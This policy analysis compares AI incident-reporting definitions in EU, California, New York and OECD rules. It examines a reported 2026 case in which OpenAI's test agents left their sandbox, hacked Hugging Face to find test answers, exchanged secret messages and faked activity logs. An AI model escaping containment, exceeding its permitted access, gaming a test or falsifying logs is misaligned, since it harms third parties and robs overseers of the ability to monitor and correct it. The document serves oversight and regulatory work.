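- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
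- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five-day category is the closest thing in EU law to WHO's list of diseases. It includes "(self-)exfiltration" even when nobody is hurt. Exfiltration happens when someone without authorization, or the model itself, accesses or transfers the model's weights from secure storage. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

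However, this category does not clearly fit the Act's definition of a serious incident. None of the four harms in Article 3(49) is a cybersecurity breach, and under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a theft of model weights with no further consequences is not a serious incident. The AI Office could reply that the theft is itself serious harm to property. A signatory that did not report the theft would be taking a risk, but the legal case for requiring a report from a company that had not signed is weaker.

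The code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle," which seems to include the period before release. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's exclusion of testing before a model goes on the market. The exclusion poses less of a problem when the model is already on the market.

Companies do not have to report near misses on their own, however many they have. They mention near misses only when those are part of a pattern connected to an actual serious incident.

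The European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to file. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the final one.

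### California's critical safety incident

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers the developers of frontier models. It defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that the law calls a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
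- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

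Catastrophic risk is defined separately as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

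The threshold of 50 people applies to only some critical safety incidents. One injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. The threshold applies when a catastrophic risk materializes, and indirectly when a model deceives its developer, because the deception counts only if it shows that a disaster of that size has become materially more likely.

Only the deception criterion can apply before anyone is harmed, as Gomez and colleagues also note. It is still harder to apply than WHO's list, because a developer has to judge whether its model was being deceptive, whether the deception targeted its controls or monitoring, and whether the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The criterion requires a report only if all three are true.

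The law excludes a model's deception of its developer only when it happens in a test "designed to elicit this behavior." Developers often build tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and without an exclusion they might have to report the deception these tests were meant to produce. If a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its hacking skills, the exclusion should not apply. This distinction soon mattered, because some of the breakouts that companies disclosed in summer 2026 happened during tests.

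Under the law's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition, so a loss of control that has not yet injured anyone does not trigger it unless it also meets the deception criterion.

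The report is short and gives the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The last item shows that California's definition, unlike the EU's rules for high-risk systems, can cover a model the public has never used. Members of the public can also file reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

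SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" a second time, in the part of California's Labor Code that deals with employees who raise concerns. Gomez and colleagues quote this version as covering unauthorized access to weights that leads to property damage, as well as death or injury. The difference is small, but it leaves California law with two definitions of the same term, as the United States once had for a suspected smallpox case.

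### New York and the OECD

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A company that operates in both states will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline.

An earlier version of the New York bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. That threshold was higher than California's, but the bill also covered events that had not yet caused harm, including the theft or escape of a model's weights, if they gave demonstrable evidence that critical harm had become more likely. When New York adopted California's wording, it lowered the casualty threshold but gave up this broader coverage of events before harm occurs. The two states' definitions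 are now consistent, so any gap in California's is also in New York's.

The OECD's definitions are not law and set no deadlines. Besides its general definition of an AI incident, the OECD has one for a "serious AI incident," which is close to the EU's. Usefully, the OECD's version counts a violation of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect rights, only if it is "serious." The EU left that word out of its law, and the Commission is now trying to put the idea back through guidance. The OECD also includes serious harm to communities, and harm that arises while a system is in development.

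### How the definitions compare

The table compares the definitions on six questions. The column for high-risk systems uses the Commission's draft guidance where the Act does not address a question.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models under the code | California and New York | OECD: serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is actual harm required? | Yes, although an infringement of rights obligations is enough | Mostly; a serious cybersecurity breach is listed separately | Yes, except for deception that raises catastrophic risk | Yes; potential harm is a "hazard" |
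| How large? | One death or serious injury; irreversible disruption; large-scale infringement of rights; serious damage | Same harms as the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | One injury for stolen weights or loss of control; otherwise linked to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | One death or serious injury; irreversible disruption; serious violation of rights; serious damage |
| What causal link? | Direct or indirect; a reasonable likelihood is enough | Direct or indirect; a reasonable suspicion is enough | The event must result in or cause the harm; for catastrophic risk, the model must materially contribute | Direct or indirect |
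| Are tests excluded? | Yes, before release, except in real-world conditions | Unclear before release | Only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and only under the deception criterion | No |
| Who decides first? | The provider | The provider | The developer | Whoever uses the definition |
| How fast? | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | No deadline |

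Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt. A company that has signed the EU code should report the theft within five days, but it would have no duty to report it in California or New York. The OECD would probably call the theft a hazard.

Suppose that a chatbot helps someone make a poison that kills 20 people. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the developer has 10 days to report the deaths if it reasonably suspects that its model contributed. California's law is most naturally read as not requiring a report, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, the model did not deceive its developer, and the number of deaths is below the law's threshold of 50. A lawyer could argue that the attack was a catastrophic risk that had partly materialized, but the developer initially decides whether the incident must be reported and has little reason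 to choose that reading.

In a third case, an AI agent escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone. California's loss-of-control criterion requires an injury, and the damage is below the law's $1 billion threshold. The developer would therefore not have to report the incident unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. In the EU, the loss would probably count as serious harm to property.

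### Criteria that are too vague or too high

Gomez and colleagues argue that the EU's criterion for fundamental rights is too vague to apply. Before a developer could use it, someone would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would infringe each one, and work out how an infringement would show up in the developer's data. They also consider "serious harm to a person's health" too vague, because developers have no measurable threshold for it.

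The complaint about health is weaker than the one about rights. A company can check whether someone was hospitalized, provided it hears about the case, and medical device regulators have used similar criteria. The draft guidance helps less with rights, because it replaces one vague phrase with others, such as "significantly" and "on a large scale." A hiring system that unlawfully rejects 10,000 applicants would clearly qualify, but two careful companies could disagree about one that rejects 40.

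SB 53 has the opposite problem. Its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are precise, but many serious events fall below them. For example, Gomez and colleagues describe a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but would not reach either threshold.

Precise numerical thresholds can also be hard to apply when a report would be most useful. In the first days after a cyberattack or a poisoning, nobody may know whether there will be 30 serious injuries or 60, or whether the damage will pass $1 billion. When the cause is uncertain, the EU's rules accept a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report later, but the developer has to send the first one only after it discovers a critical safety incident.

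Gomez and colleagues point to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology failures at financial firms, as a middle way. Under DORA, firms assess an incident by criteria such as whether it affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches at least two EU countries, or costs more than €100,000. A bank can check most of these figures within a day or two.

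DORA's numbers would be hard to copy directly. Banks have outages often, so regulators can see how many reports a threshold produces and adjust it. Nobody has comparable experience with AI-caused disasters, and a €100,000 threshold could flood a small state office with reports of ordinary software faults. Using several measurable signs would still help, particularly if some were visible before the full harm was known.

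A threshold can also miss harm that builds up from many small events. SB 53 refers to "a single incident," and Gomez and colleagues find no provision for adding related incidents together. They cite the chatbot Grok, whose users, at the peak, generated about 6,700 sexualized images per hour of people who had not consented. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but the total was far worse. By contrast, DORA requires financial firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause. The EU's code for general-purpose models lets companies put similar incidents in one report, but each must already be serious on its own.

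Some harms have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. It isn't obvious when a 15-day reporting deadline would start, or which of these conversations would be the incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators set a normal range for such harms and require a report when the rate rises above it. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, then collect enough data to establish a normal rate.

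## How California's definition met its first real test

On July 21, 2026, less than seven months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and data. California officials later said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. They were clearly right about three of the law's four criteria, but the fourth is much harder to judge.

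### The breach and the disclosures that followed

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave them difficult problems, turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems, and kept them in an environment with no direct internet access. Without being told to, some of the models got out and looked for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

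Two models took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. The other, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, carried out most of it. Each model ran as many separate copies, or agents, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 700 agents were involved.

The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by the Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private collections of code.

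Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its security team stopped the attack, and the company announced it on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own security alert to July 19 and its discovery of the link to July 20.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Axios reports that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

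After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described them to California legislators on August 10, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Guru said that the Claude models had not broken out of the test environment, which an outside evaluator had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The models attacked organizations whose names resembled those in the exercise. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

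### The three criteria that require harm

SB 53's first criterion covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The agents got deep into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. The breach caused no physical injury, so this criterion would not have applied even if the agents had copied OpenAI's model weights.

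The second criterion covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The breach was arguably both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, two of the kinds of conduct the law lists (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). But it fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal commentary from the month of the breach, describes the financial harm as limited.

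The third criterion is a loss of control that causes death or injury. SB 53 does not define "loss of control." John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told legislators that the term has both technical and legal meanings, and that the company considers several factors, including whether the model was working toward the goal it had been given and whether humans could contain it. He would not say whether the breach was a loss of control until OpenAI had finished its investigation. Either way, the breach does not meet this criterion because it injured nobody.

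### The deception criterion

The fourth criterion doesn't require an injury. It applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI. The models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they might simply have used every available means to solve the problem, and no public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

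On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the breach. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The messages are weaker evidence of deception, since agents can use a forbidden channel without trying to mislead anyone. Faking logs is much harder to explain innocently, because developers rely on them to find out what their models have done. If the report is accurate, the breach probably involved deceiving the developer.

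### Was the test "designed to elicit" deception?

People disagree about whether SB 53 covers the breach, because it happened during an evaluation. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local also describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably met that condition, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

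The wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, not to hacking. If the law excluded every evaluation, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would have no purpose.

The agents' task in the July test was to find and exploit flaws in software, which they could do without deceiving OpenAI. KQED makes a similar distinction in its summary of the breach: OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company.

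A lawyer could reasonably argue the other side. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and prompted them to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths." Such a test is arguably designed to elicit attacks on security controls, no matter whose controls they are. The law also refers to the "context" of an evaluation, which could cover behavior that the test provoked by accident.

But this broader reading would remove much of the criterion's value. Developers test the hacking skills of their most capable models, sometimes with safeguards turned off, and those tests are a likely place for a model to first get around its developer's controls. Even the broader reading would not exclude everything the agents did, because some of it happened during training. OpenAI dates the first entry on the agents' message board to a training run on May 12.

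The reports don't say exactly when the agents faked their logs, so all the clearly deceptive behavior may have taken place during the hacking test. That wouldn't matter on the narrower reading.

### Did the breach show a higher risk of catastrophe?

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. They argue that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in what models can do. A breach that injured nobody and cost relatively little is also far less severe than one that kills 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

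OpenAI's own statements support the opposite view. The company called the breach "unprecedented" in July and a "warning shot" in August. It also said the breach implied that hacking abilities seen in evaluations carry over to real systems. Lindsay told legislators that AI could now carry out a complete cyberattack autonomously. These statements make it hard to dismiss the possibility that a disaster of the size SB 53 describes had become materially more likely, though they don't prove it.

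SB 53 is hard to apply here partly because it doesn't say what the risk should be compared with. If a model was already dangerous before it escaped, the escape may not have increased the risk. But an event can "demonstrate" an increased risk by showing that the danger is greater than the developer had thought. On that reading, the breach arguably qualifies.

If SB 53 did not cover the breach, the reason is therefore more likely the condition about catastrophic risk than the evaluation exclusion. Careful readers can disagree about whether the breach met that condition, and Arnold and Llerena object to making a basic report depend on such questions. A developer may have to investigate before it can answer them, although reporting is meant to give the government that kind of information.

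Anthropic's three cases are easier to classify. By Guru's account, the models used an internet connection that someone had left open, and nothing suggests they deceived Anthropic. So the deception criterion does not seem to apply, even though the models entered the systems of three real organizations. Guru also said one of the models was not a frontier model. If it was below SB 53's computing threshold, the law would have encouraged but not required Anthropic to report the incident, however serious it was.

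### The official reading

Two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on August 10. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the Office of Emergency Services had received any reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, replied that the Office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold."

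Snow called the incidents the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously breaking into the live systems of uninvolved businesses. He acknowledged that the state had learned of them through voluntary disclosures and said the Office was still evaluating the law's thresholds.

Snow did not say which criteria the Office had applied. Bauer-Kahan responded by listing thresholds for computing power, spending, deaths and injuries, and financial damage. Neither speaker mentioned deception. The committees' background paper had also left it out, describing reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The Office may have considered the deception criterion privately, but nothing said at the hearing indicated that it had.

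Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had reviewed SB 53 a year earlier, also told the hearing that a loss of control would have to create a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill's loss-of-control criterion instead requires only one injury, but that injury must have occurred. If legislators who worked on a definition mix up its parts, officials who have never had to apply it may do the same.

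The hearing also took place 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. Unless the Office had privately seen the evidence of faked logs, it reached its view without the best reason to think the deception criterion might apply. An answer of "probably not, on what we know so far" would have been easier to defend.

The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." This limit is reasonable because AI companies suffer ordinary thefts of passwords and data like other businesses, and a state office that had to review all of them could easily miss the few that involved a dangerous model. But the Hugging Face breach was unusual because, as Snow told legislators, there was no human attacker. A rule that covered only intrusions carried out by a developer's own models, without instructions to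 attack the victim, would exclude nearly all ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom's office instead told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." The law requires a yearly review of the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but not of "critical safety incident," so the review would not necessarily have found this gap. The legislature can still amend that definition at any time, and a law that starts with narrow duties may be easier to pass and then expand.

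### Whether anyone can check compliance

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders would find this difficult to check. The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and its report is exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must publish a yearly summary, but only of anonymized and combined information. If the first summary contains no incidents, the public will not know whether nothing serious happened or companies decided that their incidents did not count.

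Bauer-Kahan also thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than reports under SB 53 would have been. She had a point, because the law requires only a short report, and OpenAI had published far more than that by the end of August.

Voluntary disclosure also has limits. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted the independent investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. A short mandatory report would not have filled those gaps, but it would have given officials a reason to ask about them.

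Officials can also investigate in other ways. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the breach, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. These powers can produce much more information than an SB 53 report, but prosecutors can use them only if they already know something has happened.

### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

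The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) largely supports him. It defined an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. Two of these seem to fit the breach: a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The bill did not require an injury or exclude incidents that happened during evaluations.

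OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of event, or something comparably grave. This resembles the hardest condition to meet in SB 53's deception criterion, but SB 1047 set a lower damage threshold and required neither deception nor a material increase in risk. Wiener's claim is therefore probably right, though "would have been covered" is a little too certain.

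SB 1047 would also have set a shorter deadline, giving a developer 72 hours to report to the attorney general after learning of an incident or having enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. OpenAI announced the breach one day after connecting it to its own models, so the deadline would have made little difference in July. It might have mattered in May or June, if OpenAI had recognized what its agents were doing.

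An early version of SB 53 was also broader than the final law. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a draft that required developers to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights. Developers also had to report a loss of control if it caused death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property," and deception by a model even if it did not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe.

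Legislators removed all three broader provisions within about two months. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), from September, explains that they reduced certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm." This was one of several changes they made to answer the bill's opponents. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

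| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53, draft of July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does a loss of control count? | When unrequested autonomous behavior or a critical failure of controls demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | When it causes death, injury or damage to rights in money or property | When it causes death or injury |
| When does deceiving the developer count? | No separate criterion | When it subverts controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | Same as the draft, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
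| Would the Hugging Face breach have been reportable? | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |

The draft would probably have covered the breach in two ways. A regulator could have treated Hugging Face's costs of containing and investigating the attack as financial damage caused by a loss of control. The faked logs could also have met the deception criterion without any argument about catastrophic risk.

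### Foreseen, but tied to injury

SB 53 was written with events like this one in mind. Its opening findings name AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers of advanced models. They also say that reporting should help the government respond when models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public." But the law's criterion for loss of control requires someone to be hurt, and nobody was hurt in the first publicly confirmed cases.

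If SB 53 had covered a loss of control that injured nobody, and OpenAI had treated what its team saw in late May as one, it would have had to report it within 15 days, by mid-June. That was more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the 15 days had started with the alert on June 27, the report would have been due on July 12, while the attack was under way.

An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. The Office of Emergency Services would have had to understand a short description of an unfamiliar problem and persuade OpenAI to act on it. OpenAI would also have had to recognize that it had something to report. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the agents' message board, although one of its teams had seen an agent using the board more than a month earlier.

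## Writing criteria for AI harms that have not yet happened

A rule that covers a loss of control before it injures anyone is hard to write because legislators have few past cases to work from, and none for the worst outcomes. They have to decide which warning signs must be reported and whether to count events that ended harmlessly. They also need a way to keep people who have never dealt with a catastrophe familiar with the rules for one.

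### Triggers that apply before anyone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues propose three conditions that together justify a pre-harm trigger:

- There is only a short time in which anyone can act.
- Without action, severe and irreversible harm is highly likely.
- No single party can see both the source of the risk and the harm that results.

A rule that applies only after an injury depends on information the AI developer probably doesn't have. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the developer can't recall the copies, so the first hours or days matter most. The developer may know about the theft, but any attack that follows will happen on other people's systems, and the developer may never learn of it. Similarly, when a model helps someone with a biological weapon, the developer can read the conversation but can't see what the user does next.

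The condition about likelihood is the weakest of the three. Nobody has enough records of frontier model thefts to calculate how often severe harm follows, and most thefts might lead to none. If legislators required evidence that harm was highly likely, they might never adopt a pre-harm trigger. It would make more sense to weigh the likelihood against the size of the harm, so that even a 1% chance of mass casualties could meet the condition. That is closer to the reasoning behind the World Health Organization's list, which makes a single case of smallpox reportable.

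The main objection to requiring reports before harm occurs is that many would describe events that would never have caused harm. Legislators can limit the number of these reports by listing only a few events and choosing ones that people can observe. A developer can usually establish whether someone copied its model weights, but it would struggle to apply a test like SB 53's condition about catastrophic risk.

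Gomez and colleagues' list has three entries: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of model weights; and loss of control by the developer. Theft of weights is the clearest. The other two still need definitions. For example, a model that explains basic toxicology to a student has not necessarily helped anyone build a weapon.

### Counting near misses

A pre-harm trigger applies while serious harm may still happen, so the first priority is preventing it. Near-miss reports are meant to help other people avoid the same failure, since the danger has usually passed.

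Other industries already collect information about near misses. Gomez and colleagues cite international aviation rules that require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules that treat near misses as data for managing risk. They found no binding AI rules that required near-miss reports as of April 2026. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

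It is hard to decide how close an event must come to causing harm to count as a near miss, because one can imagine almost any software fault leading to a disaster. Gomez and colleagues narrow the category to closely averted incidents that reveal a weakness affecting other systems or countries. The second condition helps because engineers can check whether other products share a flaw. "Closely averted" is still vague, but nuclear regulators have made a similar idea more concrete.

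### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues built both ideas into a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. That decision has to come early enough for countries to help contain the harm, as *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a blog post about the framework, explains. The researchers started with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI rules, incident databases and other fields, and reduced them to eight. An official works through them in order:

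1. **AI causation:** Did an AI system help cause the event?
2. **Scope:** Does existing law exclude this kind of event, such as military use?
3. **Immediate escalation:** Is it one of the three events on the pre-harm list?
4. **Pattern:** Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. **Harm:** What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
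6. **Spread:** Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility:** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** Did a closely averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert", which means they should share information or offer support, and "discard", which means no international response is needed. Events on the pre-harm list are escalated immediately. Other events are escalated if the harm is at least severe and spreads across borders.

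The researchers then applied the framework to ten documented incidents. For each one, they asked whether it would have escalated, at which step, and on what evidence. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
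| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Large numbers of ChatGPT users showed signs of serious psychological problems | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
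| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed AI involvement | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

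The researchers report that the framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role. The near-miss criterion was useful for Moltbook, where the actual harm was level 2 or 3 but attackers with the same access could have caused harm at level 4 or 5.

The study identifies four patterns in existing rules that cause officials to miss incidents:

- Rules require confirmed harm even when the risk calls for earlier action.
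- Officials assess each incident alone, so they miss harm that builds up.
- Legal thresholds use terms that nobody can test in practice.
- Rules treat continuing harms as if they were single events.

According to Gomez and colleagues, these patterns arise because a trigger works only if people have agreed on what it covers and someone has the data needed to apply it. Better wording will not help if the developer, the victim and the regulator each hold a piece of evidence that means little without the rest.

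The study is a useful first test, but weak evidence that the framework works. The researchers designed the criteria, chose the incidents and decided which outcomes were right. They acknowledge that other people might judge the same cases differently and that ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk. The sample also provides almost no evidence about false alarms, because none of the three discarded cases was a minor AI failure of the kind that officials would see most often. Those cases involved unconfirmed AI use, a military exclusion, and a system that had not caused the attack.

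Some of the outcomes are also hard to derive from the criteria. The espionage case escalated immediately, although it does not clearly match anything on the pre-harm list, because people were directing the model and nobody stole its weights. The coding agent's behavior led only to an alert, even though the researchers classed it as a loss-of-control case and the list includes loss of the developer's control. The Grok and ChatGPT cases escalated because of their severity, yet neither scored above level 3 in any single category on the scale's numerical descriptions. The researchers judged the combined harm to be worse than the scores indicated.

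An agency would want to find such ambiguities before a real emergency, and it can do so with little effort by walking through ten cases. The ricin case also suggests changing the framework so that officials can keep a case open as suspected. Investigators often won't know in the first days whether AI played a part, and discarding a case for that reason could mean missing an early warning.

Harm that accumulates or never stops poses a separate problem for incident definitions. Officials can group thousands of abusive images under one root cause, but psychological harm from chatbots occurs continuously in many countries. Officials who followed the framework literally would either escalate permanently or learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found "severe disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 and showed that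 the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Regulators can't count a trend like this as an incident, so they would have to monitor the rate instead.

### How the nuclear scale grades events

A graded scale covers small events as well as disasters, so the same people can use it every week.

The best-known precedent is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency developed in 1990 to explain the seriousness of events to the public. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) contains its rules. The designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

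Countries use the levels unevenly, and France is an example. The table adds up the yearly figures that the French nuclear regulator, ASNR (2026), published for nuclear installations, transport, and smaller users of radiation such as hospitals and factories.

| Level | Name | Events in France, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale (no safety significance) | 7,791 |
| 1 | Anomaly | 747 |
| 2 | Incident | 12 |
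| 3 | Serious incident | 1 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | 0 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 0 |
| 6 | Serious accident | 0 |
| 7 | Major accident | 0 |

France rated almost four events a day, 91% of them at level 0. The only level 3 event occurred in 2025 at a museum research center at the Louvre, where a worker was accidentally exposed to radiation.

Raters rate an event on its effect on people and the environment, the damage to barriers that contain radiation inside a facility, and the weakening of "defence in depth" (the layers of safeguards that prevent an accident). The final rating is the highest of the three.

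An event that only weakened safeguards can be rated no higher than level 3. For shut-down reactors and many other facilities, raters count the independent layers of safety that remained and consider how bad the accident would have been if all of them had failed. They can then raise the rating by one level for problems such as poor procedures or a single fault that disabled several safeguards.

An AI regulator could define a near miss more concretely by counting the independent safeguards that remained between a model and serious harm. If a model got past its access limits and its network filter, and only an alert employee stopped it, one safeguard was left. The count would be rough, because two AI safeguards may share a weakness. For example, a trick that fools an agent might also fool a monitor built on the same model.

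At the top levels, raters judge a large release by how much radioactive material escaped rather than how much radiation people received, which is also worth copying. The IAEA explains that a well-run evacuation can keep doses low even when the accident at the plant was severe. SB 53's loss-of-control criterion, by contrast, requires an injury. If an escaped model injures nobody because a victim's security team reacts quickly, the incident would not meet the criterion, even though the developer's failure is just as serious.

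### Does practice on small events help with large ones?

*The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014) says that the best way for raters to stay familiar with the method is to use it regularly. It recommends that each organization have a small number of people do the ratings and attend refresher courses. Staff can also practice with the worked examples at the end of every chapter on rating criteria in the INES user's manual.

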